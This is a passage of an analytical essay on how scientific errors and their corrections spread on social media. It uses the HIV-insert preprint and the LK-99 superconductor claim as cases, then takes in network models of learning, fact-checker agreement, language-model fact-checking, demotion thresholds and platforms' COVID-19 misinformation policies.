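For open argument to work as the two men hoped, somebody has to find the errors, and the corrections have to reach the people who believed them. Two scientific disputes on Twitter show that errors can be found without the corrections reaching those people.

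### The preprint about HIV

On Friday 31 January 2020, Pradhan, Pandey and colleagues (2020) posted *Uncanny similarity of unique inserts in the 2019-nCoV spike protein* on bioRxiv, a website for biology preprints (papers that have not yet been peer reviewed). They reported that the new coronavirus had four short stretches of protein that resembled parts of HIV, and that the resemblance was unlikely to be due to chance.

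Scientists found the errors the same day. The FactCheck.org article *Baseless Conspiracy Theories Claim New Coronavirus Was Bioengineered* includes some of their tweets. Silvana Konermann, a biochemist, found two of the four stretches in bat coronaviruses. HIV was the best match for only one of the other two, which was six amino acids long. Trevor Bedford, a computational biologist in Seattle, pointed out that stretches that short match a huge variety of organisms.

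Proteins use 20 kinds of amino acid, so there are 20⁶, or 64 million, possible sequences of six. If all were equally common, a database of 6.4 billion amino acids would contain about 100 copies of each by chance.

The authors withdrew the paper on Sunday, two days after posting it, and said they would revise it in response to other researchers' comments. Steven Salzberg, a biomedical engineer who had criticised the paper, told BuzzFeed News in *Shoddy Coronavirus Studies Are Going Viral And Stoking Panic* that the authors would have waited months to learn about the flaws if they had gone through a journal.

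This kind of scrutiny does not always happen. Haunschild and Bornmann looked for early warnings on Twitter about three COVID-19 papers that journals later retracted (*Can tweets be used to detect problems early with scientific papers?*, 2021). They found tweets casting doubt on two of the papers shortly after publication, but none casting doubt on the third.

The claim about HIV spread at least as quickly as the criticism. A scientist in India shared it with more than 200,000 Twitter followers, writing "Scary if true". Eric Feigl-Ding, a health economist affiliated with Harvard, wrote nine tweets about it. He called the findings "very intriguing" but also warned that nobody had reviewed them. Users retweeted his posts on this and an earlier preprint hundreds or thousands of times before he deleted them. On the day the paper appeared, the blog ZeroHedge used it in an article suggesting that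 the virus was an engineered weapon. The next day, the blog added some of Feigl-Ding's more cautious tweets but left most of the article unchanged.

Russell Neches, who studies viruses and had asked scientists on Twitter to review coronavirus preprints, thought much of the harm came in the first hours, when the paper was drawing a lot of attention and no scientist had yet commented beneath it.

The withdrawal did not stop the claim from spreading either. On the Monday, one user sent the paper to 18,000 followers and accused the press of playing it down. Luc Montagnier, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering HIV, later made a similar claim, which Science Feedback examined in *Claim by Nobel laureate Luc Montagnier that the novel coronavirus is man-made*.

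*Clickbait or conspiracy?* (Bauer, Heimstädt and colleagues, 2023) mapped who had discussed a preprint on Twitter. It found that scientists engaged with the preprint heavily but could not dampen conspiracy theorists' enthusiasm for it. A summary of the study, *Preprints, conspiracy theories and the need for platform governance* (Bauer and Heimstädt, 2023), adds that the two groups were about the same size but hardly interacted. Scientists mostly retweeted one another's comments, while conspiracy theorists mostly wrote their own tweets about the preprint.

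The criticism therefore appeared in the same place as the claim, and in similar quantity, but it circulated largely among people who already agreed with it. Mill would not have been surprised that it failed to persuade partisans. His argument depends on the effect on bystanders, and a map of people who post cannot show what people who only read came to believe.

The dispute also settled less than it seemed to. The claim that four stretches of protein matched HIV was unverified, but a scientist could check it against a public database in an afternoon. Where the virus came from was a separate question and remained open.

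### LK-99

On 22 July 2023, a team linked to the Quantum Energy Research Centre, a start-up in Seoul, claimed that a compound called LK-99 was a superconductor at room temperature and ordinary pressure. A superconductor carries electricity without resistance. All confirmed examples need extreme cold or enormous pressure, so one that worked in everyday conditions could transform power grids and much else. The team reported a sharp drop in resistance and posted a video of a small sample partly floating over a magnet.

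The papers drew huge attention within hours, according to Scientific American. Alex Kaplan, a former physics student at Princeton, read about them on Hacker News and tweeted that this might be the biggest physics discovery of his lifetime. The tweet received more than 132,000 likes, according to DT Next's *LK-99 is the superconductor of the summer*, and 30 million views, according to Wise's *The Floating Speck That Promised to Change the World*. A physicist interviewed for KUNC's *Scientists are skeptical of mysterious supposedly superconductive material* (2023) thought the video had made the difference, saying that "nobody cares about a resistance versus temperature curve."

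Testing the claim was tedious, but many laboratories could try it because the recipe took four days and needed no highly specialised equipment, according to *Physics World*. Before the end of July, Kumar, Karn and Awana (2023) reported in *Synthesis of possible room temperature superconductor LK-99* that their sample showed no bulk superconductivity. Garisto (2023) describes in *Nature* how researchers assembled the rest of the case against the claim in August.

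| Date in 2023 | Who | What they reported |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Peking University | Their samples also half-floated, because of ferromagnetism, the ordinary magnetism of iron |
| 8 August | Chinese Academy of Sciences | A sample that was 70% copper sulphide showed a similar drop in resistance near 112 °C; a sample with 5% did not |
| 14 August | Max Planck Institute, Stuttgart | Pure crystals of LK-99 are purple, transparent and insulating |

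Some of the people who saw what was wrong were ones a journal might never have asked to review the paper. Derrick VanGennep, a former physicist who worked in finance, noticed that one edge of the floating sample seemed to stick to the magnet. He glued iron filings to a pellet of graphite and filmed it behaving the same way. Prashant Jain, a chemist, saw that the South Korean team had reported its drop in resistance at 104.8 °C. He specialises in copper sulphide, which changes its structure at 104 °C, and the team had found copper sulphide in its sample.

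The pure crystals came just over three weeks after the LK-99 claim. Slower work reached the same result. In November, researchers who thought the first experiments had been hasty returned to the question, and *Replication and study of anomalies in LK-99* (2023) also attributes the anomalies to copper sulphide. Research on related materials continues, but *Glassy magnetic freezing of interacting clusters in LK-99-family materials* (2026) looks for superconductivity at lower temperatures and sets the original claim aside.

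In the LK-99 case, the correction had a better chance of reaching the public because it came while people were still paying attention. Kim, Luo and Jho (2025), in *Perception and argumentation in the LK-99 superconductivity controversy*, collected Korean news articles and YouTube material from July 2023 to August 2024. The main refutations came in August 2023, and that month accounted for 66% of the articles and 77% of the 71,096 comments. Coverage rose only slightly when a committee of Korean specialists announced on 13 December 2023 that it had found no evidence of superconductivity.

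Scientists had little control over what that audience heard. The 20 most popular channels made 12.6% of the videos and drew 76% of the views, and only three of them specialised in science. Articles and videos were mostly positive throughout the period, while commenters were more sceptical. Kim and colleagues used a language model to look for recognisable forms of argument, such as an appeal to expert opinion, and found none in about 80% of comments. Such software has trouble finding arguments in short comments, but short comments probably also did little to settle the physics.

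Experiments settled whether LK-99 was a superconductor. The excitement on social media seems to have persuaded dozens of groups to drop other work and try the same recipe, and to have brought the claim to the attention of a copper sulphide chemist. Those groups might have tested LK-99 anyway, but probably not all in the same three weeks.

### Why a well-connected group can give up too soon

The philosopher Kevin Zollman showed in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007) that sharing every result with everyone as fast as possible can backfire, even if everybody is honest and reasons correctly. Both cases, by contrast, seem to support such fast sharing, at least among scientists.

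Zollman adapted a model by the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal. In the model, each person repeatedly chooses between a familiar option, whose success rate everyone knows, and a new option that may be better or worse. People try whichever they currently think is better and share their results with the people they are connected to. They learn about the new option only from those who try it.

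Suppose four doctors have an old treatment that works for 50% of patients. They know that a new one works for either 60% or 40%, but not which. The true figure is 60%. All four start out 70% confident that the new treatment is better, so each gives it to ten patients. By chance, it helps 3 of the first doctor's patients, 4 of the second's, 5 of the third's and 6 of the fourth's.

A success is 1.5 times as likely if the true rate is 60% as if it is 40% (0.6 ÷ 0.4), so each success multiplies the odds in favour of the new treatment by 1.5, and each failure divides them by 1.5. If all four doctors share all their results, they see 18 successes and 22 failures. The four extra failures lower the odds from 2.33 (70 to 30) to 2.33 ÷ 1.5⁴, or 0.46, a confidence of 32%.

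Now suppose instead that the doctors stand in a line, and each one hears only from those next to them.

| Doctor | Patients helped, out of 10 | Confidence if all share | Confidence in a line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 32% | 17% |
| 2 | 4 | 32% | 17% |
| 3 | 5 | 32% | 70% |
| 4 | 6 | 32% | 84% |

When all four doctors share their results, they all return to the old treatment. Nobody tries the new one again, so they get no further evidence about it and never correct the mistake. When they are connected in a line instead, doctors 3 and 4 never learn how badly doctor 1's patients did, so they keep using the new treatment. If it then helps six in ten patients, doctor 2 hears enough from doctor 3 to return to it after two more rounds, and doctor 1 returns to it two rounds later.

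The chance that the fully connected group gives up in the first round is about 4%. In the line, all four doctors can give up at once only if doctors 1 and 2 together have a bad run and doctors 3 and 4 independently have one too, which happens at most about 0.3% of the time. The line is slower, though, because good results also take longer to spread along it. In Zollman's simulations, fully connected groups settled on an answer sooner but were right less often than sparsely connected groups.

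Zollman's *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010) uses the history of ulcer research as an example. In 1954, an American doctor looked for bacteria in stomach samples from more than 1,000 patients and found none, partly because of the stain used. Most researchers then dropped the idea that bacteria caused ulcers. In the 1980s, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren showed that a bacterium caused most ulcers.

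### How often does this happen?

Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor tested the result in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) by running the model with many other settings. Sparse connections made groups more reliable only when the problem was hard, with a small group, small samples and two options that were nearly as good as each other. Otherwise, densely connected groups were about as reliable and much faster. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor warned against basing advice for real scientific communities on a result that depends so much on the model's settings.

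In the example with the doctors, if each doctor treated 100 patients a round instead of ten, the chance that the fully connected group would give up in the first round would drop from 4% to less than one in 50,000. Forty doctors with ten patients each would be just as unlikely to do so, because the pooled sample is the same size.

LK-99 was an easy problem in this sense. Dozens of laboratories tested it, and a material that conducts without resistance is very different from one that does not, so one unlucky sample could not mislead researchers for long. The HIV claim was even easier because anyone who searched the database would find the same matches.

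Many contested questions in medicine are hard to settle because a treatment may help only slightly, the early trials may be small, and only a few teams may be able to run another. Zollman's effect may appear only in a narrow range of conditions, but easy questions get settled quickly, so the questions that remain open probably fall within that range more often than questions in general do. Still, real scientists may not give up as the model's doctors do. They can disagree about whether a trial was any good, and a funding agency can pay someone to test an unfashionable idea.

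### Sharing only some of the evidence

Both sides of that dispute assumed that people pass on every result. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2020), by James Owen Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, drops that assumption to model how the tobacco industry promoted genuine studies that happened to suit it. In the model, scientists share all their results with one another. Policymakers do no research, and hear from some of the scientists and from a propagandist who passes on only results that favour the worse option. The scientists can become almost certain of the truth while the policymakers become almost certain of the opposite, even though no one has told them anything false.

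Suppose a company sells the old treatment and pays for small studies of the new one, with ten patients in each. The new treatment works 60% of the time, but in about one study in six it will help four patients or fewer. Out of 60 studies, the company can expect about ten that it can publicize to make the new treatment look bad. A reader who starts out 70% confident in the new treatment and sees just two studies in which four out of ten patients recovered will fall to 32%. If the company had put all 600 patients into one study, the chance of fewer than half recovering would have been less than one in a million. Many small studies are therefore much more useful to a propagandist than one large one.

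Journalists can mislead readers in the same way even when no company is involved. Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner found that when journalists try to be fair by reporting one result from each side, they can make lopsided evidence look balanced. O'Connor and Weatherall's book *The Misinformation Age* (2019) develops the idea for a general audience.

Social media users also choose which results to pass on. *Here's Your Evidence* (2024), a study of public discussion of COVID-19 research on Twitter, found that posts and users opposing the scientific consensus were outnumbered by those supporting it but still heavily over-represented, partly because papers that favoured their position got disproportionate attention. This created a false impression of how divided scientists were. *Misrepresenting scientific consensus on COVID-19* (Efstratiou and Caulfield, 2021) describes a similar pattern in the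 attention Twitter users gave to dissenting scientists.

Engagement-based ranking can add to this. If a surprising result draws more reactions than an expected one, the feed will show people an unrepresentative sample of the evidence, even though nobody intends to deceive them. Millions of people saw the LK-99 sample float, but far fewer probably saw a graph from a laboratory that found no effect.

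Repetition makes this worse because readers can mistake one study for several, whereas in the model people count each result once. Someone who is 70% confident in the new treatment should become 51% confident after hearing of one study in which it helped four patients out of ten. If they see the same study in another post and take it for a second one, their confidence falls to 32%.

### When wide circulation helps

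A large audience helps most with questions that many people can test separately and that have a clear answer. Each new reader may have the right laboratory or an obscure piece of knowledge, such as the temperature at which copper sulphide changes its structure. Extra readers do not harm the evidence, because no single result carries much weight.

Wide circulation does the most damage when the only evidence is a few noisy results and almost nobody who sees them can add more. The *Chicago Tribune*'s story about the doctor who died after a vaccination reported a single death, and its huge audience produced no further evidence about the cause. Early studies of ivermectin and hydroxychloroquine are a similar case. *Retraction distraction*, from the American consumer group CSPI, notes that people still cite some of them as evidence after better trials found that neither drug worked. It also reports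 that papers journals later retract get more attention before retraction than comparable papers do.

Timing also matters. The refutations of LK-99 arrived in the month when most people were talking about it. A decisive drug trial may take a year, and by then people are discussing other things and remember the early result.

In a later paper, Zollman found that a community can keep a neglected idea alive either by limiting how much people hear from one another or by having some members who are hard to persuade. Either can help, because the disagreement lasts long enough for better evidence to come in and then ends. When both are present, the disagreement may never end. In the Twitter discussion of the HIV preprint, the conspiracy theorists heard little from the scientists and were also hard to persuade. Their separation might have protected an unpopular but promising idea, but in this case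 it protected a mistaken one.

This makes it hard to say how connected a feed should be. On Twitter in 2020, researchers were reading the same posts as people deciding whether to take a drug. Researchers working on a hard question may do better if some of them miss the first discouraging result, but people deciding about a drug need all the results together, weighed by someone who knows which trials were sound.

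## Why is it hard to treat reporting and debate differently?

Since researchers and patients need different things from the same posts, a service could set separate rules for reporting and debate. It would demote news posts that failed to meet something like a newspaper's standard, while posts that argue about open questions could be wrong without penalty. Newspapers treat their news pages and letters pages in roughly this way. To do the same, a service has to decide whether a post is news and, if so, whether it is accurate, and both are hard to judge.

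### Posts that do both

The "Scary if true" tweet about the HIV preprint accurately reported that the paper existed, but it also repeated the paper's false claim, which the words "if true" marked as speculation. A strict rule for news could allow the tweet because the paper was real, or demote it because the claim was false, while a loose rule for debate would allow it.

News about a dispute raises the same difficulty. "Scientists disagree over where the virus came from" is accurate as long as some scientists disagree, wherever the virus came from. If the service checks only whether the disagreement exists, authors can get any claim through by adding "some experts say". If it checks the disputed claim itself, it will demote honest reports of disputes and of spreading rumours. Authors would also adapt to the rules. The bystander at the chemical plant could ask "Are they hiding dozens of deaths?"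 and get the looser treatment for the same rumour.

The effect of a post also depends on who reads it. A virologist may take "scary if true" as a prompt to search a protein database, while a follower with no training may take it as news from a scientist. Telling that follower to look it up doesn't reliably help. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) describes five experiments in which Americans judged popular news articles, mostly within three days of publication. In the first, encouraging people to search online made them 5.7 percentage points more likely to rate a false or misleading article as true. In the second, 17.6% of those who had correctly rated an article false or misleading changed their answer to "true" after searching. People who searched for false stories often found other unreliable sites repeating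 them. The experiments ended in 2021, and search engines have changed since.

### Replies and timing

Even if a service sorted every post correctly, it would still have to rank the debate, and engagement-based ranking rewards objections as much as agreement. If X's model predicts that two more viewers in every hundred will reply that the rumour about the plant is nonsense, the rumour's score rises from 0.14 to 0.24 under the August 2026 weights. A debate section ranked this way would favour the claims people most want to argue with, including those that the evidence has already refuted.

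The strict rule for news is hard to apply because checking a report often takes longer than a post stays in the feed. A post drops out of X's feed after about two days, while professional fact-checks often take days or weeks, as Aslett and colleagues note. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) reports that even the notes X's users write have historically appeared after about 80% of a post's engagement. For an unsettled claim, the evidence may be months away. The service can hold back every unverified report, which delays news of real explosions, or let them through and correct the false ones after most of the audience has seen them.

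### How often do fact-checkers agree?

A strict rule also needs careful fact-checkers to reach the same verdict. In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021) gave three professional fact-checkers the same 207 articles, which Facebook's software had flagged for checking. All three gave the same label, such as true, misleading or false, to 49.3% of the articles. Two of the three agreed on another 42.0%, and all three differed on 8.7%. Two fact-checkers chosen at random would therefore have agreed on about 63% of the articles (49.3% plus a third of 42.0%). When they rated accuracy on a scale, their scores correlated at 0.69 for non-political articles and 0.56 for political ones.

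Aslett and colleagues hired up to six fact-checkers to judge each news article soon after publication. They measured the fact-checkers' agreement with kappa, which is 0 when people agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.42, close to the 0.38 for the Facebook articles.

Published fact-checks agree much more. *"Fact-checking" fact checkers* (2023) compared Snopes and PolitiFact, two American fact-checking organisations, on 749 claims that both had examined between 2016 and 2022. They gave 69.6% of the claims identical ratings. Most of the other differences came from their rating scales, the exact wording of the claim or the date of the check, and only one pair of verdicts contradicted each other. *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* (Markowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2023) compared *The Washington Post* and PolitiFact on statements by Donald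 Trump. The two agreed almost completely on whether a statement was basically true, but only moderately on how deceptive it was.

The gap is most likely due to how the claims were selected. Fact-checking organisations choose which claims to write about and probably prefer ones they can settle, whereas Facebook's software chose the 207 articles. Only about 6.5% of Snopes's fact-checks had a counterpart at PolitiFact. A service therefore can't infer from high agreement on published verdicts how consistent verdicts would be if it sent fact-checkers every disputed post.

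Some differences between fact-checkers' ratings come only from timing. On 9 April 2021, Snopes rated as "unproven" the claim that the rapper DMX had received a COVID-19 vaccine days before his heart attack. Three days later, PolitiFact rated it false and cited the earlier check. Each rating may have been right when it was published, but a demotion rule would have treated the same post differently depending on which rating it used.

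Specialists have the same trouble when the evidence is thin. For *Decide less, communicate more* (2025), five medical experts each judged the same five claims against the same research abstracts. Their agreement stayed low even after several rounds of improvements to the task. In 20 of the 25 judgments, the expert found no relevant abstract.

### Substitutes for a verdict

When a service can't get a quick and consistent verdict on a post, it can use something easier to observe. Publisher ratings are the fastest option because they exist before the post does. Allen and colleagues consider them too coarse, since one outlet publishes both good and bad articles. They add that trust ratings mostly reflect how familiar people are with a publisher, which penalises accurate publishers that are new or specialised.

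In Aslett and colleagues' first experiment, participants evaluated true articles from low-quality sites 2,782 times, and false or misleading articles from any site 2,275 times. A rule against low-quality sites would therefore have demoted more true articles than false ones in that sample. The same rule would not have demoted the *Chicago Tribune*'s misleading headline about the doctor who died, because the newspaper has a good rating.

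Official positions are public and consistent, and they are usually right on settled questions. But a service that enforced them would also have enforced the early advice on how the coronavirus spread, which health agencies later revised.

A survey of experts suits an unsettled claim better than a yes or no because it gives a proportion. But surveys take time, and the result depends on who counts as an expert. The experts may also have formed their views from the same few studies, which would make fifty matching answers much weaker evidence than fifty independent ones. Most experts can also be wrong. In the 1970s, a survey of stomach specialists would probably have found very few who thought bacteria caused ulcers, though bacteria are now known to cause many of them.

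Some services have tried giving news its own page, as Facebook did in the United States with a news tab from 2019 until 2024. Such a tab selects content by publisher, so it has the same errors as publisher ratings: it includes newspapers' opinion columns and leaves out eyewitnesses' posts. It also doesn't change the main feed.

Topic communities with their own rules are the closest match to a newspaper's separate pages. On Reddit, volunteer moderators can require published research in one forum and welcome speculation in another. This works for people who enter a forum knowing its rules, but people also share posts outside the forum. Most of the people who saw Alex Kaplan's tweet about LK-99 had probably never visited Hacker News, the discussion site where Kaplan found the claim.

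### Can language models sort the posts?

A language model can read the post itself and answer in seconds, and X's users already ask its chatbot, Grok, to check posts. In *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) collected 47,899 such requests from January and February 2026. Of the posts for which they could recover an answer, Grok rated 40.0% true, 37.9% false and 20.0% mixed, and gave no verdict on the rest.

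*@Grok Is This True?*, a 2026 study by Renault and colleagues, compared Grok's verdicts on 100 posts with those of human fact-checkers. Grok agreed with a fact-checker 54.5% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0% of the time. Wack and Warren cite a larger sample of 188 posts from the same research, with figures of 57.9% and 59.3%. On ordinary posts, Grok agreed with fact-checkers nearly as often as they agreed with one another, though neither rate was very high. It had more trouble with breaking news. *Grok shows 'flaws' in fact-checking Israel-Iran war* (Chopra, 2025) reports that in June 2025, researchers at DFRLab, which studies disinformation, found that Grok gave inaccurate and contradictory answers about the war.

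The difficulty depends largely on whether someone has already checked the claim. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna and Yan, 2025) tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had rated on its six-point scale. According to Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, the best set-up scored 0.27 on its own and 0.90 when the researchers supplied summaries of PolitiFact's articles. The score, macro F1, averages performance across the six ratings, and 1 is perfect. Newer models would probably do better without the summaries. But for an unsettled claim, there is no finished fact-check to supply.

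Tests can also overstate a model's accuracy by giving it evidence published after the claim. Lu and Setiawan (2026), in *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, checked claims first with documents published by the date of the claim, and then with all the documents in the collection. Accuracy rose from 78.2% to 84.4%. They attribute only about half of the gain to hindsight, because the larger collection also contained more evidence in general. They found almost no difference on a second set of claims with few later documents. Their test left out every claim whose correct label was "not enough evidence", so it doesn't measure performance on unsettled claims.

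Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, tested four models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on 150 claims whose evidence points both ways. Each model received the evidence that human annotators had collected. The instructions described the label "conflicting" in detail, told the models not to pick a side when it applied, and included three worked examples. The models still answered "supports" or "refutes" for between 21% and 48% of the claims. With a neutral prompt that only named the possible labels, the range was 59% to 64%.

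When Xu asked separately whether the evidence was two-sided, two of the models identified the conflict in about two-thirds of the claims they had got wrong in this way. They had apparently detected the disagreement but still given a one-sided verdict. Xu switched off or minimised the models' reasoning, so they may do better with more of it. No second group of people has confirmed the original labels.

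Models also make the opposite mistake. In *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026), the model Qwen3 answered "not enough evidence" for 33.7% of the scientific claims that the evidence supported. Another model, Mistral, answered "support" for 179 claims that lacked enough evidence, compared with 35 for Qwen3. The study also tested a rule that answered "not enough evidence" whenever a language model and a second program disagreed. With Qwen3, this rule corrected 11 wrong verdicts but overruled 133 correct ones.

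A system's performance on one kind of claim is a poor guide to its performance on another. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) found that the system that did best on claims written by biomedical experts had a macro F1 of 0.70 on those claims, but 0.31 on climate claims from social media. They tested older, smaller models than Xu did, but a service would also have to handle a different kind of claim each time a new dispute began.

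### When is demotion worth it?

A service might avoid sorting claims into true and false, and weigh the risks of each one instead. Let q be the chance that a claim is false, H the harm if it spreads and is false, and V the value lost if the service demotes it and it is true. Demotion does more good than harm on average when

q × H > (1 − q) × V

which is the same as q > V ÷ (V + H). If H and V are equal, the service should demote the claim when it is more likely false than true. If the harm would be three times the value, the threshold falls to 25%. A demotion that only halves a post's reach halves both sides of the inequality, so the threshold stays the same.

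The rule gives a stable answer for a settled falsehood. If there was a 98% chance that the Conservative Beaver's story about the arrest was false, demoting it is right unless V is more than 49 times H, and no reasonable estimate would put V that high.

An unsettled claim has a q somewhere in the middle, where small differences can change the decision. Suppose the harm H and the value V are both 100 units, and one panel of experts puts q at 0.6 while another puts it at 0.4. The service would demote the claim if it used the first panel's estimate and leave it alone if it used the second's. If q is 0.5, the decision depends on whether the estimated harm is greater than the estimated value.

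An error in q can also cause a large loss. With q at 0.6, the service expects demotion to prevent 60 units of harm and lose 40 units of value, a net gain of 20. If a proper reading of the evidence would have put q at 0.2, demotion would be expected to prevent only 20 units of harm and lose 80 units of value, a net loss of 60.

The threshold also depends on the reader. Suppose a post says that an existing drug cures a new disease, and q is 0.5. For a patient choosing a treatment, H might be 300 and V 100, so the threshold is 25% and the service should demote the post. A researcher looking for ideas to test would lose only some time on a false lead and might gain a lot from a true one. If H is 50 and V is 200, the threshold is 80% and the service should show the post. In this case, strict rules for news and loose rules for debate make sense as rules for different readers. But the service would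 have to know which kind of reader it was serving, and some people, such as a doctor with the disease, might be both.

### Ten thousand posts

Classification errors add up differently across a whole feed. Suppose a service runs a classifier on 10,000 posts and demotes every post it labels false. If the classifier correctly labels 80% of the false posts and 80% of the true ones, the service will demote 20% of the true posts.

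| Share of posts that are false | False posts demoted | True posts demoted | Share of demoted posts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2,400 of 3,000 | 1,400 of 7,000 | 37% |
| 10% | 800 of 1,000 | 1,800 of 9,000 | 69% |
| 1% | 80 of 100 | 1,980 of 9,900 | 96% |

The classifier is equally good in every row. In the lower two rows, most of its demotions are mistakes because there are so many more true posts for it to get wrong.

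An accuracy of 80% is realistic. Allen and colleagues built a classifier from the average ratings of 26 ordinary readers per article. It classified 82.6% of articles correctly when all three fact-checkers had agreed and 74.2% when they had not. Because mistakes are more common where fact-checkers disagree, a disproportionate share of the true posts that a service wrongly demotes will be about the open questions that the loose rule was supposed to protect.

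A service can make fewer wrong demotions by checking only posts that somebody already doubts. Of the posts that Grok judged true or false for users in Wack and Warren's study, it judged 51.4% true. If those verdicts are right, about 49% of doubted posts are false, and the same 80% classifier would be wrong in about 21% of its demotions. But people with many motivated opponents would have their posts checked more often.

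### Imperfect sorting against no sorting

These error rates are high compared with a perfect judge's, but without the classifier the service would rank by engagement alone. In the row where 10% of posts are false, the classifier leaves 7,400 posts alone, and only 200 of them (2.7%) are false. If all posts start with the same number of views and demotion halves a post's views, false posts lose 40% of their views in total and true posts lose 10%.

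A post the classifier flags in this example has a 31% chance of being false, so demoting it is worthwhile when H is more than about 2.25 times V. False instructions for treating poisoning would easily meet that condition, but most political arguments probably would not.

A classifier can also act only when its confidence is high. Abdaljalil (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, tested six language models on scientific claims and found that letting them abstain when their confidence was low reduced errors substantially, while the choice of model mattered much less. If a cautious classifier catches only 400 of the 1,000 false posts but wrongly flags 180 of the 9,000 true ones, the share of demoted posts that are true falls from 69% to 31%, and demotion is worthwhile even if H is only half of V.

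Models' confidence is an imperfect guide, particularly for claims with evidence on both sides. In one of Xu's tests, a panel of three older models rejected the claim that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen, with an average confidence of 0.96. The evidence they were given refuted the claim for healthy people, but included a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N95 masks for long periods.

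Some improvements don't require judging whether any claim is true. In Li and Gao's simulation, holding back posts unlikely to draw replies or quotes reduced the reach of low-credibility sources without lowering total engagement.

A cautious classifier would mostly catch claims that the evidence has already shown to be false. It would usually abstain on an unsettled claim. That claim would then keep the reach it got from engagement, unless the company judged it too dangerous to leave alone while the evidence came in.

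## What happened when platforms restricted claims that were still unsettled?

During the COVID-19 pandemic, Facebook, YouTube and Twitter judged some claims too dangerous to leave alone while scientists gathered evidence. They removed posts, covered them with warnings or reduced their reach, relying mostly on health agencies to identify false claims. The agencies were right about some disputed claims and wrong about others, and one question on which Facebook sided with them is still open.

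### Three sets of rules

Facebook's policy, described by Rosen and Lyons (2019) in *Remove, Reduce, Inform*, was to remove posts that broke its rules, limit the spread of problematic posts that didn't, and give people extra information so that they could choose what to read or share. In the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, it removed misinformation that could lead to "imminent physical harm", such as the claim that drinking bleach cures the virus. Outside fact-checkers reviewed other doubtful posts, and Facebook demoted those they rated false and added warnings.

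Software then looked for copies of the fact-checked stories. According to *An Update on Our Work to Keep People Informed and Limit Misinformation* (Rosen, 2020), about 4,000 fact-checking articles led to warnings on about 40 million posts in March 2020, an average of 10,000 posts per article. A single fact-check could therefore put warnings on thousands of posts, whether or not the check was correct.

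Facebook also exempted opinion, which was the closest any of the three came to a newspaper's separate letters page. Scientific American's *Climate Denial Spreads on Facebook as Scientists Face Restrictions* describes how the exemption worked in 2020. The CO2 Coalition, which thinks carbon dioxide emissions are beneficial, posted a newspaper editorial in which two of its members made a claim of fact, that climate models were overblown. Climate scientists in Facebook's fact-checking network rated it false. Weeks later the rating disappeared. The group and the fact-checkers both said Facebook had asked for this because the piece was opinion, but Facebook said the fact-checkers had decided. The climate scientist Katharine Hayhoe, however, could not pay to promote videos that explained established science and had been reviewed by government scientists. Facebook classed climate change as a political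 subject, and Hayhoe would not hand over the personal details it required of political advertisers.

YouTube's *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2* says that popularity and newness are good guides to music, but that accuracy matters more than engagement for news, science and history. From 2017, YouTube gave priority to "authoritative" publishers in search results and in the list of videos to watch next. For "Brexit", 93% of the top ten search results came from such channels. From January 2019, YouTube also recommended fewer "borderline" videos, which came close to breaking its rules. Up to nine evaluators judged each video in a sample, with doctors assessing medical claims, and software used their judgments to assess the rest.

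Like publisher ratings, this preference can be applied without judging each claim, and it can penalise accurate outsiders. During the pandemic, YouTube also removed videos, taking down about 200,000 by October 2020. A company executive confirmed the approximate figure in testimony quoted by Raskin (2025), a Democratic congressman.

Only Twitter wrote separate rules for unsettled claims. In May 2020, it published a grid that combined the type of claim with its potential harm. The Independent's *Twitter will hide 'misleading' coronavirus tweets with warnings* gives the definitions, while Kan's (2020) *Twitter Moves to Curb COVID-19 Conspiracy Theories With Warnings, Labels* and Becker's Hospital Review's *Twitter to label, remove misleading COVID-19 content* describe the penalties.

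| Type of claim | Meaning | Moderate harm | Severe harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading | Experts, such as health authorities, have confirmed that it is false or misleading | Label | Removal |
| Disputed | Its accuracy or credibility is "contested or unknown" | Label | Warning that hides the post until the user clicks |
| Unverified | Nobody had confirmed it when the user shared it | No action | No action |

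Twitter judged a claim's harm by how likely it was to hurt people who believed it, and how soon. The company told Kan that the claim "wearing a mask will get you sick" could put people at risk, while "COVID came from a lab in China" posed no immediate danger. Nick Pickles, its public policy director, said in The Express Tribune's *Twitter will now add warnings, labels to misleading coronavirus tweets* (2020) that Twitter was "reflecting the debate, rather than stating the outcome of deliberation".

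The grid's "disputed" row combined settled but contested claims with unsettled ones, so readers could not tell from a label which kind they were looking at. Twitter also took sides in its labelling. The warning placed over a post said that it conflicted with the guidance of public health experts, and Twitter (2020) says that labelled posts also had reduced visibility, although followers could still see them. Twitter was therefore demoting claims whose truth it described as unknown.

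Twitter applied a blunter rule alongside the grid. According to its *Updating our approach to misleading information*, the company had broadened its policy in March 2020 to cover posts that went directly against guidance from health authorities. This made official guidance the test of whether a claim was true.

### Where the virus came from

The Facebook rule that attracted the most criticism concerned the origin of the virus. In public argument, people often confused the claim that scientists had engineered the virus with the claim that it had escaped from a laboratory. An unaltered virus can also escape, for example if a researcher catches it while handling samples from bats. Facebook banned claims that COVID-19 was "man-made or manufactured". The table sets out the main possibilities next to that wording, and the last column gives the views that American intelligence agencies published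 in June 2023.

| Possible origin | Did the wording cover it? | Intelligence agencies' view |
|---|---|---|
| An infected animal passed the virus to people | No | Four agencies and the National Intelligence Council thought natural exposure most likely |
| A natural virus infected a researcher or escaped from a laboratory | No | The FBI and the Department of Energy thought a laboratory incident of some kind most likely |
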